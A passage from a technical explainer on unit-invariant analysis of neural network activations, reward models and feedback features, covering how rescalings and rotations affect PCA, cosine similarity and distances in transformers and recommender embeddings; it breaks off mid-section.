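# Unit-Invariant Analysis of Activations, Rewards and Feedback Features

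## What a change of units is, and which measurements depend on it

Unit-invariant analysis is a way of studying neural networks, and the human feedback that developers use to train them, through results that do not depend on the scale of measurement. Converting heights from inches to centimetres does not change the people measured, but it can change the results of several standard tools of data analysis, including principal component analysis, cosine similarity and ordinary distance. Researchers routinely apply these tools to the internal numbers of language models, which have no standard unit. When they find that two concepts lie "close together" inside a model, or that one direction "explains most of the variance", the finding may reflect either the model or the scale of the numbers.

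### Activations, readout vectors and rewards

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called the activation, written h. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this list has 4,096 entries. A feature is a measurable property of an input or a response. It may correspond to one entry of h, to a direction in the space of activations, or to an entry in a dictionary learned by a second network.

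To estimate a property from an activation h, researchers often compute a weighted sum, w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, usually with a constant b added. The vector of weights w is called the readout vector. A linear probe is a classifier that uses this sum as its score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Moving an activation any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

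A reward model, which developers train on human comparisons to give each response a score, typically ends in the same operation. In the standard design that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a single weight vector that turns the last activation into one number, r = w·h + b. The training data are pairs of responses together with a rater's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model connects choices to scores by making the probability that the rater prefers response 1 to response 2 the logistic function of the score difference:

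P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the probability, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring instrument.

A score alone does not explain why a rater preferred one response, so researchers also look at feedback features. These are properties, such as length or tone, that differ between the two responses and may account for the choice. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers used one language model to help brainstorm candidate features and another to compare the paired responses on each feature. They then estimated from about 15,000 human comparisons how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that a person prefers a response.

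Feedback features have units. An analyst can count length in words or characters, and rate tone from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. A rescaling, or change of units, multiplies each feature by its own positive constant, so the feature vector h becomes Dh, where D is a diagonal matrix of these constants. Rescalings are a subset of the invertible linear maps, which also include rotations. A result is invariant under a class of transformations if none of them changes it.

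### Four formulas

The Euclidean distance between two vectors u and v is the ordinary straight-line distance,

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

and their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

Covariance concerns two features over a whole dataset. It is the average product of their deviations from their means,

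cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x]) (y − E[y])]

and the covariance of a feature with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ collects all these numbers in a table, with the variances on the diagonal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which the data vary most. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe it as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the unit vectors v that satisfy

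Σv = λv

The eigenvalue λ is the variance along v, so dividing it by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of the variance that the component explains. The components are at right angles to each other.

### Friendliness and length

An invented set of chatbot responses has two features, friendliness in points on a rating scale and length in hundreds of words. An analyst has subtracted the averages, so (0, 0) is the average response and (1, 1) is a response one point friendlier and a hundred words longer than average. Both features have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The analyst then switches to measuring length in tens of words, which multiplies every length value by ten without changing the responses.

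In the old units, the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 1.5 out of a total of 2. Friendliness and length contribute equally to it, and it explains 75% of the variance. The new units raise the variance of length to 100 and the covariance to 5, because the variance scales with the square of the conversion factor and the covariance scales with the factor itself. The eigenvalues become about 100.25 and 0.75, and the first component, now about (0.05, 1.00), explains 99% of the variance. Someone who saw only the old output would report that responses tend to be friendly and long together, while someone who saw only the new output would report that responses differ almost entirely in length.

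Cosine similarity also depends on the units. With length measured in hundreds of words, a response that is friendlier and longer than average, (1, 1), and one that is friendlier and shorter, (1, −1), have a cosine of 0. In tens of words they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), and their cosine is (1 − 100)/101, or about −0.98, so two unrelated deviations become almost opposite. Nearest neighbours can change too. In hundreds of words, the response (0, 1) is closer to the average response than (3, 0) is, at distance 1 rather than 3. In tens of words, (0, 1) becomes (0, 10), which is at distance 10, so (3, 0) is closer.

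A formula in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows what happened here. Lengths and angles both come from an inner product, ordinarily the dot product u·v. Taking the dot product after a map D gives the same number as taking uᵀGv in the old coordinates, with G = DᵀD. In the example, G has 1 and 100 on its diagonal, so length in words counts a hundred times as heavily in every product as it did before. Euclidean geometry always contains an exchange rate between features, and the choice of units sets it even if the analyst didn't mean to choose one. One point of friendliness is the same distance as a hundred words in the old units and ten words in the new ones.

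The effect also appears in real measurements. Leznik (2026), in *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)*, ran PCA on the height, weight and chest circumference of ten army cadets, once in centimetres and kilograms and once in inches and pounds. The largest eigenvalue rose from 75.93 to 193.00, mainly because converting kilograms to pounds multiplies each weight by 2.2 and the variance of weight by nearly five. In the first component, the coefficient of height also switched sign relative to that of weight.

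*A Scale Invariance Property of PCA* (Landy, 2026) considers what happens to the components when one gradually stretches a single feature. Each component's eigenvalue grows unless the component is exactly at right angles to that feature, but no eigenvalue overtakes the next larger one. The largest component therefore stays the largest, and it is the one that turns towards the stretched feature. In the example, the smaller eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 0.75, still well below 1.5, where the larger one began. Landy cautiously concludes that the k-th component more or less keeps its character if the change of scale is not too large. But even a factor of two, from counting length in fifties of words, moves the first component to (0.29, 0.96) and its share to 86%. When two components have nearly equal variances, a small change of scale can make them swap directions abruptly.

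### Which measures survive which changes

Several common measures avoid the problem by taking the exchange rate from the data. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two features by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). It is 0.5 in the old units and 5/(1 × 10) = 0.5 in the new ones. Rank correlation correlates the features' ranks instead of their values, so it stays the same even if length is replaced by its logarithm. Correlation PCA is PCA on the correlation matrix, which is equivalent to PCA on features standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both unit systems, its first component is (0.71, 0.71) and explains 75% of the variance.

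For distances, the counterpart is the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the whole covariance matrix:

d(u, v) = √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v))

The Mahalanobis distance from the average response is 1.15 for (0, 1) and 3.46 for (3, 0), whether the analyst counts length in hundreds or tens of words. It is the Euclidean distance after whitening, a linear map that makes the features uncorrelated with variance one.

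| Measure | One common factor for all features | Rotation | Separate factor for each feature | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Euclidean distance | Changes, but the order of neighbours stays | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Covariance PCA | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Correlation PCA | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
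| Mahalanobis distance | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Pearson correlation of two features | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Rank correlation of two features | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |

For PCA, "same" means that each component's share of the variance is unchanged and the components rotate with the data. Scaling all coordinates by a common factor still multiplies the covariance eigenvalues by the square of that factor. The entries for correlation and Mahalanobis distance assume that the analyst recomputes the standard deviations or Σ in the new coordinates. With the old Σ, Mahalanobis distance depends on the units as much as any other distance does.

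The results in the correlation-based rows don't change when each feature is rescaled separately, but they can change under rotation. Rotating the axes of the example by 45 degrees gives two new features, which are, up to a constant, the sum of friendliness and length and the difference between them. Their variances are 1.5 and 0.5, and their covariance is zero. Covariance PCA still finds a component with 75% of the variance. Correlation PCA first sets both variances to 1, which leaves the identity matrix, so every direction explains exactly half of the variance and the pattern is lost. This hardly matters for heights and weights, because nobody has a reason to mix the two axes, but it matters for activations, because researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space rather than a single coordinate. The choice of axes then needs as much justification as the choice of units.

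Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a longer audit for interpretability research, which studies what a network's internal numbers represent, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They report that rotations and rescaling by a common factor preserve cosines and leading principal subspaces. Rotations also preserve norms and distances, but rescaling does not. The quantities that every invertible map preserves are mostly about dimension, such as the exact rank of a set of activations or the dimension in which two subspaces intersect, and they provide much less information about a model than a cosine appears to.

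A change of units can change cosine similarity, even though *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) lists "scale invariance" among the measure's attractions. That description is correct for multiplying one whole vector by a positive number, which leaves its angles with other vectors unchanged. A change of units instead multiplies one feature by the same number across all vectors, which can change the angles between them.

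Some changes of unit also move the zero, as the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. Such a shift does not change distances. It does not change covariances either, as Sebastian Raschka's *Does mean centering or feature scaling affect a Principal Component Analysis?* shows by direct calculation, but cosines depend on where the zero is. For example, adding 1 to every friendliness rating turns the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.6. Subtracting the mean first removes this dependence but not the dependence on scale.

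### Activations and readout vectors transform oppositely

A readout vector has as many entries as an activation, and software stores both in the same format, but a change of units affects them differently. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each point of friendliness and one for each extra hundred words, so w = (1, 1). A response with one point of friendliness and one hundred extra words is h = (1, 1), and it scores 2. If length is measured in tens of words instead, the response becomes h = (1, 10). One point per hundred words is a tenth of a point per ten words, so the readout vector becomes w = (1, 0.1), and the score is still 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

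In general, when h becomes Dh, the readout vector has to become the inverse transpose of D times w, written D⁻ᵀw. The two changes cancel:

(D⁻ᵀw)·(Dh) = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = w·h

For a rescaling, this means dividing each weight by the factor that multiplies its feature. The identity holds for every invertible D. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to each coordinate. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) derives from the chain rule that they transform in the same way as the readout vector, even when the change of coordinates is not linear.

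Scores therefore stay the same under any invertible map, provided the weights are rewritten to match, but a comparison between a readout vector and a direction in activation space can change. Before the change of units, the weights (1, 1) and the direction (1, 1) have cosine 1. Afterwards they are (1, 0.1) and (1, 10), with cosine 0.20, even though the reward model and the responses are the same.

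Interpretability researchers routinely compute cosines between probe weights, which are readout vectors, and steering vectors, which are displacements added to activations to alter a model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that converts readout vectors into displacements consistently under all invertible maps is the one that sends everything to zero. An inner product supplies a conversion, but it stays consistent only under transformations that preserve that inner product. Under rotations, readout vectors and displacements transform in the same way, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. This may be why the difference between them is easy to miss.

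Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, found that the direction that represents a feature in an activation can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it out. The two have to line up closely only if both vectors have lengths near 1, and a change of units changes those lengths.

The identity above covers a converted readout vector, but a probe retrained in the new units can come out different because most probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. With length in hundreds of words, a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty; the equivalent weight of 0.1 in tens of words adds 0.01. The penalty therefore favours features with large numerical values, so Tsatsos standardised every coordinate before training. Dividing each resulting weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts the probe to raw units and keeps the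 scores the same, but the raw vector generally points in a different direction from the standardised one. Two directions must therefore be in the same coordinate system before their cosine is computed. To measure how far a direction had turned between a base model and each successor, Tsatsos first scaled both models' activations using the base model's standard deviations.

### Which scale, if any, is the right one?

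Researchers usually respond by standardising the features, often without saying so. *High Dimensional Semiparametric Scale-Invariant Principal Component Analysis* (2014) reports that a large part of the work that claims to use PCA actually uses the correlation version, and that statisticians still disagree about when to prefer it. Leznik objects that standardising makes every feature count equally, whatever its true spread. An activation coordinate that barely varies ends up as large as one that varies a lot. This inflates noise if the small coordinate is noise, but it helps if later layers multiply that coordinate by a large weight, because the coordinate then matters despite its small spread. The covariance matrix cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no information about what the network does with its activations afterwards.

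One could instead use the scale that training produced, provided that training fixes one. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed a class of recommender models where it does not. The training objective depends on dot products between users and items, and the individual dimensions can be rescaled freely without changing those products. Under one such rescaling, each item is similar only to itself by cosine similarity. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the objective causes the problem, not the cosine, and that the freedom disappears when training holds all vectors to length one. This seems right, but it helps only with models trained that way.

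Landy writes that it is "almost never clear" which choice of units is right for a given application. People can at least debate the units for words and rating points by discussing what they care about. To choose units for an activation's coordinates, they have to start with the network and ask how many different scales would have produced exactly the same outputs.

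## Rescalings that leave a network's behaviour unchanged

The transformations that leave a network's behaviour unchanged depend on where in the network a researcher reads the activation. At some points the weights can absorb any invertible map without changing the outputs. Many interpretability studies take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its result. In most current models, the weights can absorb little more there than rotations and one common scale factor, neither of which changes cosine similarity.

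### Changing the units of one layer

Suppose the rest of the network uses an activation h only through a weight matrix W, so it receives y = Wh. Each row of W is a readout vector, so the cancellation shown earlier for one readout vector applies to every row. If h becomes Dh and W becomes WD⁻¹, the rest of the network receives (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh, which is the same y, and therefore computes the same outputs. This is a function-preserving transformation, and some papers call the freedom to make such a change "gauge freedom".

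The argument requires that h affect the output only through W, because any other part of the network that used h would now receive Dh and need its own correction. It also requires the network to produce Dh. If h comes from a linear map, h = Vx, replacing V with DV does this without changing the architecture. If there is a nonlinear function between V and h, the replacement works only when applying D before the function has the same effect as applying it afterwards. For any other D, one has to add a multiplication to the network.

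Cain inserted such multiplications into trained networks to measure how much the geometry changes while the predictions stay fixed. In a small classifier for images of handwritten digits, Cain multiplied the hidden activations by D and compensated in the final weights. The prediction for every test image stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.133 on average. Cain also compared each activation's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of members that two sets share divided by the number that occur in either. The overlap averaged 0.72. Cain takes this to mean that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, but the figure is closer to 16%. Two sets of ten that share m members have an overlap of m/(20 − m), which is 0.72 when m is about 8.4.

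In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the cosines changed by 0.050 on average and the overlap was again 0.72. Cain then varied the condition number of D, the ratio of its strongest stretch to its weakest. At a condition number of 1, the cosines do not change. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, the overlap fell to 0.63, and 37% of the activations had a different nearest neighbour, although the predictions stayed identical throughout.

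Algebra guarantees the identical predictions, so the informative numbers are the sizes of the distortions, which depend on Cain's choice of D. They show how much the geometry could vary between equivalent networks, but not how much it does vary between networks that people train. Both networks were also small and had no residual stream. Cain names residual pathways and normalisation layers as possible further constraints, and these turn out to matter a great deal.

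### ReLU and gated units

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of two kinds of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens (the words or word pieces of the text), and MLP blocks process each token separately. An MLP block multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

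In older models the nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z)

so one can multiply all the weights into a unit by c, divide all the weights out of it by c, and leave the network's function as it was. Each unit can have its own c. This is exactly a change of units as defined above, and the cosine between two vectors of ReLU outputs can change with it.

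Rotating a vector and then applying ReLU generally gives a different result from applying ReLU first. For example, a quarter turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a) takes (1, −1) to (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the turn sends to (0, 1). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys which changes preserve a network's behaviour for different activation functions. With the S-shaped function tanh, one can flip a unit's sign but not change its scale. With either function, one can also swap whole units. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved under stated conditions that no other such changes exist. ReLU networks can have further, hidden ones, so a list of the known changes gives a minimum.

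Many current models use gated units instead. The value of hidden unit i is then a product,

f(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

where f is a smooth nonlinear function and gᵢ and uᵢ are weight vectors. The factor with uᵢ is linear, so one can multiply uᵢ by c and divide the unit's outgoing weights by c. The factor with gᵢ has no such freedom, because f(cz) is generally not c times f(z). van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *FPTQuant*, use the freedom in the linear branch to compress language models. They look for an equivalent set of weights whose activations have fewer extreme values, because a 4-bit number can hold such activations with less error. A rotation that mixes the hidden units would help too, but the weights cannot fully absorb it, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes.

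### Values, queries and keys

For each token, a head in an attention block computes a weighted average of vectors called values, one from each token it can attend to, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The averaging does not mix the coordinates of a value vector, so one can multiply all of a head's values by any invertible matrix T, and cancel it with the inverse of T in the output matrix, without changing the head's output. In some models, several heads share one set of values, so they must also share T.

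The attention weights come from dot products between a query vector q, computed from the current token, and a key vector k, computed from each token it attends to. A query acts on a key as a readout vector acts on an activation. Replacing k with Dk and q with D⁻ᵀq leaves the dot product unchanged. In the simplest attention design, D can be any invertible matrix.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, restricts this. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The dot product then depends on how far apart two tokens are. D must commute with all these rotations for the rewritten weights to give the same dot products at every distance. Yao and colleagues prove that, when the speeds all differ, D can still rotate each pair by its own angle and multiply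 it by its own positive factor. For a head with 128 dimensions, this restriction cuts the number of free parameters from 128² = 16,384 to 128.

Even this can change cosines. The keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Doubling the first pair of coordinates in every key and halving it in every query leaves all attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), and their cosine becomes 3/5.

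KeyDiff, a method for saving memory on long texts, uses the cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. They dispute that cosines between keys can explain what the model computes, but not that KeyDiff performs well.

### The residual stream

Each block reads from the residual stream, and the model adds the block's output back to it. Before a block reads the stream, most current models apply RMS normalisation, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides the vector x by its root mean square, rms(x), and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned gain gᵢ:

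RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / rms(x), with rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

*SliceGPT* (2024) contains the theorem that one can rotate this stream without changing the model's output. The steps are short.

1. Fold the gains into the weights that follow. Multiplying by gains and then by W is the same as multiplying by W diag(g), so the gains can all become 1. *QuaRot* (2024) makes this an explicit condition, because a rotation does not commute with unequal gains.
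2. Rotate the stream by Q. A rotation preserves length, so rms(Qx) = rms(x), and normalising Qx gives Q times the normalised x.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on its input side, which undoes the rotation, and every matrix that writes to it by Q on its output side. The table of word vectors at the start gets the same treatment.
4. Add the results. The stream was x and a block wrote z, so the new sum is Qx + Qz = Q(x + z).

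The last step requires the same Q everywhere, because a block's output and the stream must be in the same coordinates when the model adds them. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, describes a single rotation that all layers share. LayerNorm, an older scheme, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which gives the direction (1, 1, …, 1) a special role. A general rotation then no longer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights recovers the RMS case.

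A general rescaling fails at step 2. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5, so the normalisation divides the first vector by 1.44 times as much as before and the second by 1.71 times as much. This change depends on the input, so no fixed matrix can correct it. Scaling all coordinates by the same factor leaves the result unchanged, because the normalisation divides that factor out.

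Normalization divides out a scaling factor even when the factor differs for each token. Van Breugel and colleagues use this to rescale every token's residual activation to a standard length, adjusting the blocks' outputs to match. The network's output stays the same, but the distances between different tokens' activations change, and their principal components can change too. The cosines between activations do not change, because each vector keeps its direction.

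| Where one reads the activation | Changes that the weights can absorb | Cosine between two activations |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMS normalisation | A rotation and one common factor | Same |
| Normalised activation, after the gains | A separate factor for each coordinate | Can change |
| ReLU outputs | A separate positive factor for each unit | Can change |
| Hidden values of gated units | A separate factor for each unit | Can change |
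| Values inside a head | Any invertible map | Can change |
| Queries or keys without RoPE | Any invertible map | Can change |
| Queries or keys with RoPE | A rotation and a positive factor for each pair of coordinates | Can change |

The rescaling in the second row is easy to overlook because the gains are applied to the vector that a block receives, not to the stream itself. Multiplying a gain by c doesn't change the network's behaviour if one divides the next weights for that coordinate by c. But it can change the cosine between two activations. The normalised activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0, and a gain of 3 on the second coordinate changes it to −0.8. Two researchers who study the same layer of the same model can therefore get different cosines if one saves the activations before the normalisation and the other after it.

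Cain's general claim that hidden representations have coordinates only up to an arbitrary invertible map is therefore too strong for a transformer's residual stream. Yao and colleagues agree that the query-key freedom does not rule out any claims about angles in the residual stream. Results about individual coordinates are less safe, since a rotation replaces every coordinate with a mixture of the original ones.

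### A recommender model with arbitrary cosines

Steck and colleagues work with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its input is a table X that records which users have consumed which items, with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row for every item and k columns. Row i of B is the embedding of item i, the vector that represents it. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has consumed. The predicted interest of a user in an item is the dot product of their embeddings.

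Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a regulariser, a penalty on large values that reduces overfitting. Steck and colleagues compare two common ones:

- the product penalty, λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- the separate penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix and λ sets the strength.

With the product penalty, both the error and the penalty depend on A and B only through ABᵀ. Take any diagonal matrix D with positive entries, and replace A with AD and B with BD⁻¹. The product is

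(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

so the new pair fits exactly as well as the old one and makes the same predictions. The dot products between items, however, were BBᵀ and are now BD⁻²Bᵀ. Training gives no reason to prefer one D over another, and the cosines between items depend on which one it happens to produce.

To see how far this can go, write X in terms of its singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are directions at right angles in the space of items and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength σᵢ of each. The best product is then

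ABᵀ = VSVᵀ

where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²). One can divide S between A and B in any proportion. Suppose there are two items, V has the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the entries of S are 0.9 and 0.3. If A receives all of S, then B = V and the cosine between the items is 0. If A and B each receive the square root of S, the cosine is 0.5, and if B receives all of it, the cosine is 0.8. The predictions are identical in all three cases.

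Choosing B = V makes the cosine similarity between any two different items zero whenever the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, because V is then a square matrix whose rows are all at right angles. Practical models use far fewer dimensions than items. Their cosine similarities are still arbitrary, but choosing B = V need not make them all zero.

The separate penalty removes the freedom to rescale each dimension. Suppose one column of XA has squared length p² and the matching column of B has squared length q². Rescaling that dimension by d changes their part of the penalty to d²p² + q²/d², which is smallest when the two terms are equal, so each dimension has a single best scale. The only remaining freedom is to rotate all the embeddings together, which doesn't change their cosines.

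Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items with known clusters. They assigned the items at random to 5 clusters, gave each user preferences among the clusters, and made some items much more popular than others. They then trained 50-dimensional embeddings and checked whether the cosines between items revealed the clusters. With the product penalty, three reasonable choices of D produced vastly different cosines, and the separate penalty produced different ones again. They compared the results by eye and reported no score for how well each recovered the clusters, so the simulation shows that the cosines vary with these choices but doesn't rank them.

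The separate penalty gives unique similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the most meaningful ones. They also cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted new data better, so a developer who chooses a recommender by its predictions may well end up with arbitrary cosines. One way to avoid this is to compare users by their rows in the predicted table XABᵀ, which does not depend on D.

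### Normalising during training

In reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* proposes keeping every item vector at length one during training. The constraint has to apply then, because the cosine formula already divides by the lengths, so normalising afterwards doesn't change any cosine.

The reply contains a proof that no diagonal D, apart from the identity, keeps all the item vectors at length one. The proof has a gap, because stretching one axis can offset shrinking another. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) can become (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5 but keeps their lengths at one. A third item at (1, 0) would rule this change out, since its length would become 1.22. The unit-length constraint does rule out such rescalings when there are at least as many items as dimensions and their coordinates have no special pattern. Real catalogues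 easily meet these conditions, so the conclusion holds for them.

Many embedding models already work this way. You's examples include SimCLR for images and CLIP for images and text, whose training normalises the vectors before comparing them. The RMS normalisation in a transformer has a related effect. It makes the computation depend on Euclidean length, so a rescaling that distorts lengths unevenly changes the output.

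Training on normalised vectors determines the cosines and usually makes them useful, but it doesn't guarantee that cosine is the best measure available. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector, and checked them against labels for how similar two sentences are. On ten of the encoders, most of them trained for cosine comparison, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. But E5-Mistral did better with other measures, even though it was also trained for cosine comparison. Multilingual BERT had no such training, yet it did not do better with other measures.

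### Does training give the scale a meaning?

The hidden layers of a language model mostly lack such a constraint, but weight decay, a standard part of training, still influences their scales. It steadily pulls all weights towards zero, much as a penalty on their squares would. For a ReLU unit with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, rescaling by c changes the sum of squared weights to c²‖a‖² + ‖b‖²/c². This sum is smallest when the rescaled incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, as with the separate penalty in the recommender, so weight decay favours this balanced version of the unit over its equivalents.

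Moving the weights along a free direction leaves the network's function unchanged, so the loss stays constant and a plain gradient step has no component along that direction. Practical optimisers add momentum and other corrections to the gradient. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that because of these additions, their updates partly moved the weights along free directions in small training runs. Morrow also counts these directions, which make up half of the dimensions of the query and key weights in a single head of full width. With H narrower heads the share falls to 1/(2H), or about 4% for 12 heads, and RoPE reduces it further.

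The scale found in a trained model depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the amount of weight decay, as well as on the data. Cain concludes from this that researchers should either use quantities that no invertible map can change or state a fixed choice of coordinates, such as whitening. Others disagree, arguing that training produces one particular set of weights and that its geometry is a fact about the model being studied.

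Yao and colleagues accept the second view, within limits. They say that such a fact belongs to the weights and the training procedure together, and that anyone who wants to claim more should show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs, which they note researchers rarely do. This seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof. KeyDiff's good results suggest that the scale of trained keys contains something useful, but finding out whether that comes from the task, weight decay or the starting weights would require repeated training. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* concedes that weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and batch normalisation each lead to their own scaling, and that their combined effect over many layers is opaque.

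### A few very large coordinates

Cosines in the residual stream do not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but they can still be uninformative. The dot product in the cosine formula has one term for each coordinate, so each coordinate's contribution can be measured. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions in the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Each model had 768 coordinates per layer, and in the later layers between one and five of them dominated. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

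A large constant coordinate would only push all cosines towards 1. If two perpendicular unit vectors both gain an extra coordinate C, their cosine becomes C²/(C² + 1), which is 0.99 for C = 10. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why certain tokens in image models look almost the same across unrelated images. But the large coordinates in language models also vary from token to token, so they can determine which pairs count as similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained less than 3% of the variance of the old ones.

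They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine dominated the predictions far less, although the mismatch was milder in BERT. Standardising every coordinate brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

Those models are old, but Parupudi finds the same problem in newer ones with up to seven billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 19 encoders, Parupudi computed the share of total variance in the single most variable coordinate. The share is highest in GPT-2, at 41%, and the cosine between two random sentences there averages 0.996. Other measures improve on cosine more when this share is larger, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the encoders. On the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the similarity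 labels by an average of 0.055, from a cosine baseline of 0.324.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance from these nine encoders. This raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and shrank the advantage of the alternatives by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, presumably because those directions carried useful information. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause cosine's disadvantage on the nine encoders, though removing them also removes whatever else they encode, as Parupudi acknowledges.

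The large coordinates help the model predict words. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examines last-layer coordinates that take extreme values for most inputs, and finds them in many modern language models. Removing a very small number of them significantly harms the model. They raise the probability of frequent words, which is a sensible default guess, and the remaining coordinates counteract them where a frequent word would be out of place. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a coordinate can matter to the predictions and still account for a far larger share of the cosine than of the model's behaviour.

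A rotation that leaves the network's function unchanged can remove extreme values from a coordinate. *QuaRot* uses such rotations to spread these values over many coordinates so that 4-bit numbers can represent them. The direction in which the activations vary most keeps its share of the variance, and every cosine in the residual stream stays the same. Some alternatives to cosine similarity are less robust. The best single alternative in Parupudi's tests ranks the coordinates within each vector and compares the two rankings, so its result could change under a rotation that doesn't affect the model's outputs.

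## Principal components and sparse autoencoders under rescaling

Researchers mostly use PCA or sparse autoencoders to find features in activations without specifying them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Both methods minimise squared reconstruction error, so a feature with values ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

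For PCA this follows from Pythagoras. If x̂ is the projection of a centred activation x onto the components one keeps, then

‖x‖² = ‖x̂‖² + ‖x − x̂‖²

The total variance is the variance kept plus the average reconstruction error over the data. The total is fixed, so the directions that keep the most variance also leave the smallest error.

Suppose the analyst keeps only the first component in the example of friendliness and length. With length in hundreds of words, the component leaves out 25% of the variance of each feature. With length in tens of words, its share of the total variance rises from 75% to 99%, but it leaves out 75% of the variance of friendliness. The same thing happens on a larger scale in language models.

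### Covariance PCA, correlation PCA and a proposal in between

Correlation PCA minimises the same error after dividing each feature's share of it by that feature's variance:

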